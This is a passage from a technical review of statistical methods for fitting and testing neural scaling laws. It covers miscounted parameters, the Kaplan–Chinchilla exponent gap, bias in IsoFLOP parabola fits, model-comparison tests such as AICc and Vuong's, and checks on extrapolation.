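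To find out what would have changed the results, Schaeffer and colleagues distorted the counts deliberately, in four ways.

- Multiplying every count by a constant $m$ is the uniform miscount described earlier, which changes $A$ but not the exponent. The best number of tokens per recorded weight shifts by about $1/m$, as one would expect from a change of units. (One figure caption in the paper gives the shift as $m^{\alpha}$, which disagrees with the derivation in the appendix.)
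- Adding a constant to every count changes the exponent. As the constant went from about −40 million to +40 million, the fitted $\alpha$ rose from 0.199 to 0.481. The floor $E$ rose too, from 1.565 to 1.897.
- Raising the counts to a power $s$ divides the exponent by $s$. This error is hard to catch because the distorted data still follow a perfect power law, and the residuals show nothing.
- Random errors widen the intervals and pull the exponent towards zero. For a straight line on log-log axes, they multiply it by $V/(V+\sigma^2)$, where $V$ is the variance of the log sizes and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the log error. With sizes spread evenly over Chinchilla's range, $V$ is about 2.9, so 10% errors barely matter, but errors with $\sigma = 1$ would lower the exponent by a quarter. Human timings of tasks have random errors nearly that large.

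Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that Chinchilla's results withstand sizable perturbations. That seems right for the discrepancies they found in the published counts, but the additive case is less reassuring. If $\beta$ stays at 0.366, their range for $\alpha$ lowers the exponent for the best model size from 0.65 to 0.43. With a hundredfold increase in compute, the best model would be 20 times larger under the first exponent and about 7 times larger under the second. An error of 40 million is extreme when the smallest model has 42 million weights, but leaving out the embeddings removes 16 million of those.

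### Why Kaplan's exponent was higher

Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters out of the parameter count $N$ and found that the best model size grows with compute with an exponent of 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them and got about 0.50. Pearce and Song asked whether this difference in counting could alone explain the gap in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024).

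The embeddings are not a constant. If designers make networks deeper in proportion to their width, the other weights grow with the cube of the width, while the embeddings grow only in proportion to it. With $n$ for the non-embedding weights, Pearce and Song therefore modelled the total as

$$N = n + \omega\,n^{1/3}$$

and estimated $\omega$ at 47,491 from Chinchilla's models. They substituted this into the loss formula, replaced compute with non-embedding compute, $6nD$, and solved for the best $n$ at each budget. The result is not a power law. The table gives its local exponent, calculated from their formula with the refitted Chinchilla coefficients.

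| Non-embedding weights in the best model | Embeddings as a share of all weights | Local exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 99% | 0.78 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.52 |

Kaplan's models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion non-embedding weights, so a power law fitted to them has an exponent averaged over most of that range. Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 models across the same range and fitted a power law to the most efficient ones. They got an exponent of 0.78 with the refitted coefficients and 0.74 with the published ones.

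This calculation takes a formula fitted to models with at least 44 million weights and applies it to models with fewer than half a million. Their small experiment is more direct evidence. They trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million weights and analysed them twice, changing only whether the embeddings were counted. The exponent was 0.49 with all weights counted and 0.74 with the embeddings left out.

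They explain the gap between another pair of exponents the same way. Kaplan's loss scales as compute to the power −0.057, while Chinchilla's loss above its floor has an exponent of −0.155 or −0.178, depending on the coefficients. When they fit the simulated data without a floor and with non-embedding compute, they get −0.066 to −0.069. The miscount and the missing floor both contribute to this gap.

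Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation at roughly Kaplan's scale of compute in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They analysed over 900 training runs on two data sets, with models of 5 to 901 million weights. They started from a close copy of Kaplan's set-up and corrected one thing at a time, first by counting the head, the final layer that turns the network's output into token predictions.

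| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| + head counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| + shorter warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| + learning-rate decay matched to each run's length | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tuned optimiser settings, decay removed again | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Counting the head closes 0.13 to 0.17 of a gap of about 0.34, more than any other single correction. Kaplan's learning-rate warmup, the period at the start of training when the rate climbs to its full value, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. For small models, that was longer than the optimal training run at their compute budget, so they needed extra tokens to get through it. As a result, the optimal model size appeared to grow too quickly with compute.

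The two papers disagree partly because they explain different numbers. Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88, and a later adjustment for batch size reduced it to 0.73. Porian and colleagues also reproduced the adjusted value, getting 0.717 when they kept their tuned settings but left the head out of the count again and brought back the long warmup. So the warmup probably accounts for some of the adjusted gap too. Pearce and Song didn't consider the warmup, and their simulation and experiment both include very small models, for which embeddings matter most. Porian and colleagues' larger experiment is therefore better evidence of how much of the gap came from the count.

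Hoffmann's team had blamed Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, but neither study supports that explanation. In the larger experiment, matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length changed the exponent by only 0.03. In the smaller one, switching from Kaplan's schedule to Chinchilla's raised it from 0.46 to 0.49.

The warmup and the batch size also cause input errors, though less obviously. The formula's $L(N,D)$ is supposed to be the loss of a well-trained model. If the training recipe suits large models better than small ones, the recorded losses for the small models are too high, and recounting the weights won't fix that. A high $R^2$ doesn't rule this out. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, the copy of Kaplan's set-up had an $R^2$ of 0.998 on one data set and 0.999 on the other, while the fully corrected version had 0.998 and 0.997.

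(When Schaeffer and colleagues compare their additive errors with these two papers, they quote increases in $\alpha$ from 0.072 to 0.152 and from 0.135 to 0.366. Those numbers seem to be conversions rather than fitted values. They are what one gets by holding $\beta$ at 0.366 and working back from exponents of 0.835 and 0.706, and of 0.73 and 0.50.)

### Why a parabola misses the minimum

Hoffmann and colleagues' second method avoids fitting the five-parameter formula. For each compute budget, the analyst trains models of several sizes and fits a parabola to the IsoFLOP curve, which plots loss against log size. The parabola's vertex estimates the best size for that budget, and the slope of a straight line through the log best sizes plotted against log compute gives the exponent. Meta and many other groups have used this method, Meta for Llama 3. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech,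 Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that it gives a biased answer even without any noise.

Let $u = \log(N/N_{opt})$ be the distance from the best size on a log scale. At a fixed budget, the size penalty is proportional to $e^{-\alpha u}$ and the data penalty to $e^{\beta u}$, and at the optimum their slopes cancel. Calling the size of either slope $\kappa$ and expanding around the optimum gives

$$L \approx L_{opt} + \frac{\kappa(\alpha+\beta)}{2}\left[u^2 - \frac{\alpha-\beta}{3}\,u^3\right]$$

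When $\alpha = \beta$ the cubic term disappears, the curve is symmetric, and the vertex lands on the optimum. When $\alpha$ is larger, the loss rises more steeply towards small models than towards large ones. A parabola can't be steeper on one side, so the best-fitting one moves its vertex towards the gentler side and overestimates the best size. For 15 sizes spaced evenly from $1/k$ to $k$ times the optimum, projecting the cubic term onto a straight line puts the vertex at about

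$$u \approx \frac{(\alpha-\beta)(\log k)^2}{9}$$

With the rounded Chinchilla exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, the shift is 0.003 for a twofold grid and 0.05 for a 16-fold one. Because the shift does not depend on the compute budget, it changes every best size by the same percentage, so the line's exponent is correct and only its intercept is wrong.

Czech and colleagues report intercept errors of 0.3% on the twofold grid and 4.1% on the 16-fold grid. These are percentages of the intercept's logarithm, which is −0.578 instead of −0.555 on the 16-fold grid. The token count from the fitted line is 0.3% too low on the twofold grid and 5.1% too low on the 16-fold grid. On a more lopsided surface, with one exponent three times the other, it is 23% too low on the 16-fold grid.

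A narrow grid reduces this bias but increases the bias from an off-centre grid. Grids are usually off-centre because nobody knows the best size in advance. If every grid on a symmetric surface is centred on three times the best token count, the parabola from a twofold grid overestimates that count by about 4%, and wider grids overestimate it by less. If the centring error grows with the budget, the exponent is wrong too, and the forecast error grows with extrapolation.

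### The estimated cost at Llama 3's scale

Misallocating compute wastes less of it than these percentages suggest, because the loss is flat near its minimum. Raising the budget by 1% and splitting it optimally lowers the loss by about $0.01\kappa$. Comparing this with the quadratic term above shows that a model whose log size is off by $u$ wastes about a fraction $(\alpha+\beta)u^2/2$ of its compute. A 5% error in model size therefore wastes less than 0.1% of the compute.

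The empirical result is much larger. Czech and colleagues read the Llama 3 losses off a published figure and fitted them with parabolas, which reproduced Meta's exponent for training tokens, 0.537. They then fitted the five-parameter formula to the same losses. At the compute used for the largest Llama 3 model, $3.8\times10^{25}$ operations, the parabolas gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than the formula did. Czech and colleagues estimate that training with the higher count would waste 6.5% of the compute, or \$1.4 million, with a 90% interval of \$0.4 to \$2.9 million.

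Unequal exponents explain very little of this. When the same team simulated data from their fitted Llama 3 surface, whose exponents differ by only 3%, fitting parabolas wasted only 0.2%, even on grids that drifted off-centre. Most of the rest comes from the real data, where some curves had most of their points on one side of the minimum and others were so flat that noise could move the vertex a long way. The team filtered out points far from the minimum on the longer side of a curve, and entire budgets whose curvature wasn't clearly positive. This removed nearly all of the waste. On the Chinchilla data, it cut the estimated waste from 37.9% to 12.5%.

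The 6.5% measures how far two fits disagree. It is the true waste only if the five-parameter formula holds far beyond the scale of the data, which the paper lists among its assumptions. The parabola locates each minimum without that formula, and if the formula is wrong, a well-centred grid of moderate width might give the better answer. The filtering result is more useful because it shows that the two methods agree when the curves are good.

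The dollar figure is even rougher. At the assumed \$2 per hour for an H100 chip, \$1.4 million buys 700,000 chip-hours. To complete the wasted operations in that time, each chip would have to perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second, which is close to the H100's full 16-bit speed. The paper assumes half of full speed, so the cost would be about twice as high unless that means half of the faster 8-bit speed.

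Parabolas have no bias on symmetric surfaces with perfectly centred grids, but even there their exponents had about eight times the variance of those from the full formula. An analyst would need roughly eight times as many runs to compensate. This comparison used noise that matched real experiments, so it is a stronger argument against the shortcut than the paper's worst-case exponent error of 716%. That error came from a deliberately difficult test, with noise up to four times the highest level in the first comparison.

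### Variable projection

Analysts like the parabola partly because the five-parameter fit is so easy to get wrong. Variable projection makes that fit easier. Once $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed, the formula is linear in $E$, $A$ and $B$:

$$L = E\cdot 1 + A\cdot N^{-\alpha} + B\cdot D^{-\beta}$$

Ordinary linear regression of the losses on $N^{-\alpha}$ and $D^{-\beta}$ then gives the exact best values of $E$, $A$ and $B$, without needing a starting point or stopping rule. The optimiser searches only over $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The earlier table came from a search of this type, with a one-input law's exponent fixed at 0.08, 0.15 and 0.22 and the best floor found for each.

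Czech and colleagues start with a 32-by-32 grid of exponent pairs and refine the best pair with a local search. With the same 1,024 trials, a grid over all five parameters would have only four values per parameter. The two-parameter search is also much better conditioned. In one of their examples, the fitting loss curved $3.5\times10^{11}$ times more sharply in its steepest direction than in its flattest with five parameters, but only 11 times more sharply with two. Some versions use non-negative least squares for the linear step to keep the floor and the penalties from becoming negative.

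The linear step works only for squared errors in the raw loss, but an analyst who expects noise proportional to the loss can still use that step by weighting the runs.

Even with a reliable optimiser, the fit also depends on which runs are included. Variable projection on 217 of the Chinchilla runs gives 0.567 for the exponent of the best model size, compared with 0.513 in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. A Huber fit to the same 217 runs gives 0.557, so the choice of fitting loss probably explains little of the difference. The choice of runs is a more likely cause, because excluding five runs changed the earlier refit considerably.

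### Perturb the inputs, then simulate the pipeline

The analyst should first list every input that someone else could reasonably have recorded differently. For a scaling law, these include whether to count the embeddings and the head, which formula to use for compute, which runs to exclude, and where to centre each IsoFLOP grid. A quick way to check whether an alternative count matters is to divide it by the original count for the smallest model and for the largest. If the two ratios are nearly equal, as they were for Chinchilla's three counts, the exponent will hardly change. If they differ, the analyst should refit with each count.

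When the alternatives are discrete, such as counting the embeddings or not, reporting each result is better than averaging them. Averaging the 0.49 and 0.74 from Pearce and Song's five models would give 0.62, which neither way of counting produces. When an input has a continuous error, an analyst can draw it at random from its plausible range a few hundred times and refit each time. If the errors are independent of the sampling noise, the analyst can add the squared spread of these estimates to the squared standard error. For example, a standard error of 0.018 and a spread of 0.03 give a combined standard error of 0.035.

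Refitting shows how sensitive the answer is to an input, but it can miss the bias from a shortcut that every refit uses. Extending the simulation that tested the optimiser can reveal this bias. The extended simulation starts from a law with known parameters and passes its losses through every step applied to the real ones, including any miscounts, filters and parabola fits. Pearce and Song's simulation is a good example. It started from a law with an exponent of 0.51 and returned 0.78.

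It is best to run the simulation without noise first. If the exponent is already wrong, the procedure is biased and more runs won't help. If the exponent is right, the next step is to add noise, as in the optimiser test.

Parabolas recover the optimum perfectly when the test law has $\alpha = \beta$ and the grids are centred, so a developer who tested only that case would conclude that the method works. The test should include unequal exponents and the actual, imperfect placement of the grids. It should also check forecasts at the scale where the law will be used, because an error in the exponent can look as small, within the range of the data, as a constant error in the intercept.

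## Testing the functional form of a scaling law

Once the optimiser has converged and other defensible inputs give much the same answer, any pattern left in the residuals probably comes from the formula. A high $R^2$ can hide such a pattern. *Skaling* fitted the Chinchilla formula to two grids of language-model runs, one from the Farseer project and one from Meta, and got $R^2$ values of 0.995 and 0.992 on held-out runs inside the grids. But on the Farseer grid the errors grew towards the corners, reaching several percent where model size and data were most out of balance.

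### Plotting the residuals four ways

For a law in model size $N$ and training tokens $D$, the analyst should plot the log-residuals against the logs of $N$, $D$, $D/N$ and compute $C$. All four quantities are determined by $N$ and $D$, but each plot makes different faults easier to see.

| Horizontal axis | Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| $\log N$ | Positive at both ends, negative in the middle | The floor is missing or too low, or the counts have a constant error |
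| $\log D$ | Positive only for the largest data sets | Repeated text, which lowers the loss less than fresh text |
| $\log (D/N)$ | Positive at both ends, negative in the middle, with flat plots against $N$ and $D$ | An interaction between size and data |
| $\log C$ | Positive only for the largest budgets | A training recipe that suits small runs better, or a floor that is too low |

An interaction means that the benefit of extra data depends on the size of the model. It is easy to miss because it can cancel out of the plots against $N$ and $D$. Let $x$ and $y$ be $\log N$ and $\log D$, measured from the centre of the grid, and suppose the residual is $-cxy$ with $c$ positive. On a full rectangular grid, every model size appears with data sets on both sides of the centre, so the residuals average zero at each size. They also average zero at each amount of data. But

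$$xy = \tfrac14\big[(x+y)^2 - (y-x)^2\big]$$

where $x+y$ follows compute and $y-x$ follows the ratio. The residuals are therefore positive at both ends of the ratio plot and negative in the middle, and the compute plot has the opposite pattern.

Real grids rarely include the largest models trained on the most data, because those runs cost the most, so part of the pattern usually appears in the other two plots. If a team trained every model at the same ratio, none of the plots can reveal an interaction. Small data sets also produce convincing patterns by chance. Eight residuals with random signs include five or more in a row with the same sign about 16% of the time.

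### Checking for an interaction without a fit

Any additive law has the form $L = E + f(N) + g(D)$. For two model sizes and two amounts of data, it implies

$$L(N_1,D_1) + L(N_2,D_2) = L(N_1,D_2) + L(N_2,D_1)$$

whatever $f$ and $g$ are. The analyst can check this with four runs and no optimiser. As an illustration, take the interacting law that *Skaling* fitted to the Farseer grid, with models of 200 million and 3.2 billion weights trained on 5 billion and 100 billion tokens. The small model on little data and the large model on more data have losses that add up to 2.08. The two unbalanced runs add up to 2.14. The best an additive law can do is spread this gap of 0.06 evenly, which means missing each run by about 0.015, or 1% to 2%. If each loss has noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, the gap has a standard error of 0.01, so four runs are enough to detect it.

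The check only works on raw losses. A law that is additive in the loss is not additive in its log, so computing the same sum with log losses would show an interaction that isn't there.

*Skaling* tests for additivity across the whole grid of runs. Around each run, it fits a quadratic surface in $\log N$ and $\log D$ to the nearby runs and uses the coefficient of the product term to estimate the mixed derivative $\partial^2 L/\partial N\,\partial D$, which is zero for any additive law. The estimates were mostly negative, which means that extra data helped larger models more. The paper also reports that the estimates shrink with $N$ and $D$ as power laws with exponents of about −1.1. This is weaker evidence against additivity than the consistent sign, because converting the derivative from log coordinates divides it by $ND$, so noise of constant size in those coordinates would give exponents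 of −1.

Another check is to fit each slice of the grid separately. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers on text and on simpler sequences such as random walks on graphs. For each amount of data, they fitted $L = E_D + A_D N^{-\alpha_D}$ across model sizes $N$. Under an additive law, only the floor $E_D$ would differ between slices. On one random graph, the size exponent averaged 1.03 with a standard deviation of 0.13 across slices, while the matching data exponent averaged 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.014. The larger spread in the size exponent could come from an interaction between model size and data, or from estimation error. To tell which, an analyst would need to compare the spread with each slice's confidence interval.

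### The lack-of-fit test

A formal test is available if the team trained several models at the same setting with different random seeds. Suppose there are $n$ runs at $m$ settings, with $n_i$ runs at setting $i$, and the curve has $p$ parameters. Write $\bar y_i$ for the mean log loss at a setting and $\hat y_i$ for the curve's prediction. The test statistic is

$$F = \frac{\sum_i n_i(\bar y_i - \hat y_i)^2/(m-p)}{\sum_i\sum_j (y_{ij}-\bar y_i)^2/(n-m)}$$

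The denominator estimates the noise from the scatter between repeated runs, so it doesn't depend on the curve. The numerator measures how far the averages lie from the curve. If the curve is right and the noise is normal with constant variance, both estimate the same variance and $F$ is around 1. The analyst rejects the curve if $F$ exceeds the 95th percentile of an F distribution with $m-p$ and $n-m$ degrees of freedom.

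In the running example, the true loss is $1.8 + 1.2\,C^{-0.15}$ and the analyst fits a power law without the constant. With two runs at each of five compute levels, a 10,000-fold compute range and 1% noise, $F$ is typically around 13, well above the cutoff of 5.4. Over a hundredfold range, $F$ is about 2, so the wrong curve usually passes the test. The analyst would then need about ten runs per level to catch the error nearly 90% of the time.

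If repeated runs agree to within 0.1%, the test will eventually reject formulas that are good enough for any practical purpose, so a rejection doesn't mean the error matters. The test can also reject a correct formula because the training recipe was bad. A poor learning rate shifts every run at a given setting by a similar amount, so differences between seeds don't reveal it.

Most published data sets have one run per setting, so $n = m$, the denominator has no degrees of freedom, and the F test can't be computed. Some teams repeat runs but publish only the averages. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) plots losses for small image classifiers averaged over ten seeds. Averaging makes the curves easier to read, but the F test requires the separate losses.

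Without repeated runs, a flexible regression can serve as the benchmark. Barkeshli and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the loss from $N$ and $D$, and it had considerably lower error than the Chinchilla formula on both training and validation points. Kernel regression, which works quite differently, also beat the formula. If two flexible methods predict unseen runs within the range of the data much better than the formula does, the formula is probably missing a real pattern.

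### Adding a constant, a coupling or a break

A specific alternative gives a more sensitive test. Two formulas are nested if fixing some parameters of the larger one gives the smaller one, as setting $E = 0$ removes the floor. With least squares and an unknown noise level, twice the gain in log-likelihood is

$$n\,\log\frac{SS_{small}}{SS_{large}}$$

where $SS$ is the sum of squared residuals. In large samples the analyst compares this with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom per extra parameter. With five runs at each of five levels over the hundredfold range, and 1% noise, testing for a floor catches the missing constant about three times in four. The F test catches it about half the time, because it spreads its sensitivity over every possible departure from the curve.

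The floor should usually be the first parameter to test. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving it out can easily cut the estimated exponent by more than half, which is consistent with the missing-constant example. If the analyst doesn't allow a negative floor, the 95% cutoff falls from 3.84 to 2.71, because when the true floor is zero, about half of all samples give an estimate of exactly zero.

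If the plots suggest an interaction, *Skaling* offers a formula with one more parameter than Chinchilla's:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

With $k = 1$ this is the Chinchilla formula. With $k$ below 1, extra data help large models more, as the mixed derivatives suggested. The fitted $k$ was 0.41 on the Farseer grid and 0.31 on Meta's, but 0.77 on the rebuilt Chinchilla runs. On the rebuilt Chinchilla runs, the coupled law predicted the longest training runs slightly better and the largest models slightly worse. *Skaling* attributes part of the difference between data sets to the training recipes, since poor tuning can hide or distort an interaction. An analyst who finds a low $k$ should therefore check the recipe before generalizing to other language models.

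Adding the coupling also lowered the fitted floor $E$ on the Farseer grid from 0.45 to 0.03. *Skaling* does not conclude that the floor is nearly zero, because none of the runs is large enough to distinguish a constant from a term that decays very slowly. The coupled fit predicts loss within the grid better, but its estimate of irreducible loss is even less informative.

The choice of formula has a large effect on the recommended ratio of training tokens to weights. At $2\times10^{25}$ operations, the best ratio is about 380 tokens per weight under the additive fit to the Farseer grid and 20 to 40 under the coupled fit. That is nearly 5,000 times the compute of the largest run in the grid, although the paper calls it one order of magnitude beyond the data. The coupled law's best ratio rises with compute on Meta's grid instead of falling as it does on Farseer's, so the direction isn't a general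 result.

A third extension lets the exponent change partway through the range. Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed smoothly broken power laws in 2022. With one break and a single input $x$, the formula is

$$L = E + b\,x^{-c_0}\left[1 + (x/d)^{1/f}\right]^{-c_1 f}$$

Well below $x = d$ the exponent is $c_0$, and well above it the exponent is $c_0 + c_1$. The parameter $f$ sets how gradual the change is. If there is no break, $d$ and $f$ have no effect on the curve, so the data can't determine them and the usual chi-squared cutoff does not apply. Tests for breaks over time have the same problem. To get a valid cutoff, the analyst can simulate data from the unbroken law, fit both formulas to each simulated dataset, and use the 95th percentile of the gains in fit.

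A real break can still be useless for forecasting if few runs lie beyond it. Suppose there are only two such runs, and one used ten times as much compute as the other. If the excess over the floor is a tenth of the loss and the noise is 1% of the loss, the new exponent has a standard error of about 0.06, even if the floor is known exactly. That is large for an exponent that is often around 0.15.

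### AICc and Vuong's test

Many rival formulas are not nested, so the likelihood ratio cutoff does not apply. The maximised log-likelihood also flatters whichever formula is more flexible, because the same data chose the parameters. In large samples it is too high by about the trace of $A^{-1}B$, with the two matrices from the sandwich covariance. When the model is right, $A = B$ and the trace is simply the number of parameters $p$. Akaike's criterion corrects for this, and a small-sample version, AICc, adds a further term:

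$$AICc = -2\ell(\hat\theta) + 2p + \frac{2p(p+1)}{n-p-1}$$

The difference in AICc between two models estimates $2n$ times the difference in their KL divergence from the truth, so a lower AICc is better. The relative likelihood of the worse model is $e^{-\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in AICc.

When there are few runs, the last term can determine which formula has the lower AICc. Moving from the Chinchilla formula to the coupled law raises $p$ from 6 to 7, counting the noise level. This adds 2.7 points to the AICc penalty with 50 runs, but 30 points with ten. Among scaling-law papers that report their number of data points, Li and colleagues found that most used fewer than 50. A simple formula can therefore have the lower AICc just because there are too few data to support a more complex one.

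Feng and Frank (2026) used AICc as one of several criteria in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, a study of very small language models trained on transcripts of speech around young children and on synthetic dialogue. They fitted a power law with a floor to the losses at eight data sizes, from 25,000 to 3.2 million words, with three random draws of the text at each size. Before looking at the results, they wrote down their criteria for an adequate fit. These included a weighted $R^2$ of at least 0.98 and an AICc at least 2 points below that of a straight line in the log of the data size. When they left out each size in turn, the fit also had to predict the missing loss to within two standard deviations for at least seven of the eight sizes.

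None of the main fits passed every criterion. For the smaller model on the children's transcripts, the weighted $R^2$ was 0.965, which many researchers would accept. But the AICc was 71.9 for the power law and 58.5 for the log-linear curve. The difference of 13.4 gives the power law a relative likelihood of $e^{-6.7}$, or about 0.001.

That gap is suspiciously large. The log-linear curve is a limiting case of the power law, so an unrestricted power law should fit at least as well. With eight data sizes, the penalty for its extra parameter should put it at most 5.6 points behind, or 9.3 if the noise level counts as a parameter. The rest of the gap suggests that the power law did not reach its best fit, perhaps because the floor or the exponent was bounded, or because the optimiser stopped early. The log-linear curve may still be the better summary, but 0.001 probably overstates the evidence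 for it.

The left-out sizes are more convincing evidence, although the criterion was strict. If the standard deviation at each size comes only from its three draws, even a correct formula would predict at least seven of the eight sizes only about 55% of the time. But in typical cases the power law predicted at most two. If the sizes were independent, a correct formula would do that badly less than once in 1,000 tries. The true probability is higher because each larger sample contains the smaller ones.

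The poor fit may be due to the training settings as well as the formula. Feng and Frank used the same settings at every size. When they compared these with seven alternatives in 20 cases, the original settings were never the best. Changing the settings with the amount of data might produce a curve that a power law fits. They limit their conclusion to the models and procedure they tested, which seems right.

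How much a better relative fit shows also depends on which alternative it is measured against. Barkeshli and colleagues compared their power laws with exponential curves, $a + be^{-cx}$, which have the same number of parameters. For random walks on one graph, the exponential's mean squared error was about 7 times the power law's for the size curves and 24 times for the data curves. Those margins are large, but an exponential is easy to beat when the inputs span several orders of magnitude, because almost all of its decline happens over a narrow range of scales. A log-linear curve or a coupled law would be a harder test.

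AICc gives no standard error for the difference between two models. In 1989, Quang Vuong proposed a test that does. For each run, compute $d_i$, the log-likelihood under the first model minus the log-likelihood under the second. With $\bar d$ for the mean of these differences and $s_d$ for their standard deviation,

$$V = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar d}{s_d}$$

If the two models are equally far from the truth in KL divergence, $V$ is approximately standard normal. A value above 1.96 favours the first model and a value below −1.96 favours the second. When the models differ in their number of parameters, the analyst can subtract a penalty from the total difference, as AIC does.

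Suppose we fit two rival models to the running example, a power law without a floor and a log-linear curve, using five runs at each of five compute levels over the full 10,000-fold range with 1% noise. Both models are wrong. Typically $V$ is about 8, which very strongly favours the power law. But at a million times the smallest compute, the power law predicts a loss of 1.72 and the log-linear curve predicts 1.62, while the true loss is 1.95. The test correctly identifies which model is closer to the truth within the fitted range, but that model still forecasts poorly beyond it.

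The normal approximation in Vuong's test fails when two formulas make almost the same predictions, because $s_d$ is then close to zero. Vuong's full procedure therefore starts by testing whether the differences vary at all. If they don't, more runs in the same range are unlikely to help, and the analyst needs runs where the formulas' predictions differ more.

### Predicting the largest runs

Most scaling laws are meant for extrapolation, so the most relevant test is to fit the law to small runs and predict the large ones. A random split doesn't test extrapolation, because the fit includes runs of similar size to those held out. The table gives the mean percentage errors from *Skaling* for the additive law, the coupled law and a nine-parameter law from the Farseer project.

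| Law and grid | Inside the grid | Larger models | More data | Larger models and more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, Farseer grid | 0.77 | 1.48 | 1.98 | 2.46 |
| Nine-parameter, Farseer grid | 1.73 | 2.37 | 4.13 | 2.43 |
| Coupled, Farseer grid | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 2.31 |
| Additive, Meta's grid | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.44 | 5.17 |
| Nine-parameter, Meta's grid | 1.66 | 0.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Coupled, Meta's grid | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

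The coupled law is clearly better when only one input leaves the range. The evidence is thinner in the last column, which matters most for forecasting. There, the coupled law barely improves on the additive one on the Farseer grid, and the results depend on only seven runs for Farseer and three for Meta. When *Skaling* fitted the coupled law to just the low-compute edges of the Farseer grid, using about a tenth of the compute, the law's error on the seven largest runs fell from 2.31% to 1.51%. Less data should not normally improve a forecast, so chance or the choice of runs probably has a sizable effect on these numbers.

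The held-out runs should be about as far beyond the fitted runs as the analyst plans to extrapolate. Holding out a fixed percentage of runs can make this distance much too small. If 100 runs are evenly spaced in log compute over a 1,000-fold range, holding out the top tenth means predicting runs with at most twice the compute of the largest run in the fit. In the running example, the power law without a floor was nearly right at twice the largest fitted compute but much less accurate at 100 times.

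The forecast also needs a simple baseline for comparison. Suppose the analyst fits the power law without a floor to runs up to $C = 100$ and predicts the loss at $C = 1{,}000$, where the true value is 2.226. The power law predicts 2.149, which is closer than the 2.401 obtained by assuming no improvement beyond $C = 100$. But a straight line through the last two runs, a tenfold step apart in compute, predicts 2.153 when loss is plotted against log compute. That is slightly closer still, so the forecast gives little reason to trust the power law.

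*Skaling* tested a stronger competitor of this kind, a separate one-input power law for each ratio of tokens to weights. It grouped the Farseer runs into 14 ratios and held out the eight runs that used the most compute at each. The separate power laws had a mean error of 0.99%, compared with 2.34% for the additive law and 0.60% for the coupled law, each fitted across the whole grid. The separate power laws did best at ratios near the optimum. A developer who always trains at one such ratio may therefore not need a two-input law, although the separate fits can't show which ratio to choose.

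Bryant and Liu made a wider comparison. They fitted six formulas to nine data sets and held out about a tenth of the runs, once by compute and once by the amount of data. Their own formula has three inputs: model size $N$, the number of unique training examples $D$, and the number of examples seen in training $T$, which counts repeats:

$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\frac{h}{1+h}$$

where

$$h = c\,N^{\gamma}D^{-\delta} + a\,N^{-\alpha} + b\,T^{-\beta}$$

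$L_0$ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, which the analyst can calculate in advance. The three terms in $h$ stand for overfitting, a model that is too small, and training that is too short. The formula had the lowest median error in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and the error of the best alternative was typically 1.5 times as large.

Four of the data sets came from experiments that the new formula's designers ran with heavily repeated data. The Chinchilla formula is at a disadvantage there because it makes no distinction between repeated and fresh examples. The other five were published language-model grids, on which the new formula won all ten comparisons. That is good evidence for the new formula, although its designers also ran the tests.

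Their significance test is less persuasive. They resampled the training runs 200 times, refitted both formulas to each resample, and counted how often theirs predicted the held-out runs better. They treated this count as if it came from 200 tosses of a fair coin. But the resamples aren't independent trials, because they all come from the same training runs and are tested on the same held-out runs. With 200 resamples, a win rate of 62% is significant at the 0.001 level, and with 2,000, 54% would be enough. An analyst could therefore make almost any difference significant by drawing more resamples. The win rate is still useful for describing how sensitive the ranking is to the training runs.

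### One accurate forecast

The Marin project's Delphi models provide a much longer extrapolation. The team fitted a law to small runs, registered a forecast in advance, and then trained a model with 25 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. *About Delphi*, a description of the models by the hosting company FriendliAI, gives the error in the final loss as less than 0.2%. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run. In the running example, the power law without a floor would be 11% too low at that distance, so Delphi's result is strong evidence against an error that large. Because the team registered its forecast in advance, it could not have chosen the formula after seeing the final loss.

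It is still a single forecast, and a method whose errors had a standard deviation of 1% would land within 0.2% of the truth about 16% of the time. Forecasts for several large runs would be more informative, especially if the team reported the worst error as well as the average.

The forecast also tested only one path through the combinations of model size and data. Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026), the project's description of one of the smaller models, explains that the recipe aims for compute-optimal training, not for small models trained on extra data. An additive law and a coupled law could both fit well along that path and make different predictions elsewhere.

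Another 300-fold increase in compute would be a new test of the formula. If training tokens grow with the square root of compute, the next model would need about 10 trillion of them. The developer might have to change the mix of text or repeat some of it, and a formula fitted to earlier runs would not account for the effect. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can safely cover.

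### Task scores

Developers care more about what a model can do than about its loss, and many researchers have considered task scores too erratic to predict. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that a simple law works if the ratio of tokens to weights stays fixed. They model the log of the accuracy as a power law in training compute, which with two parameters is

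$$-\log Q = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

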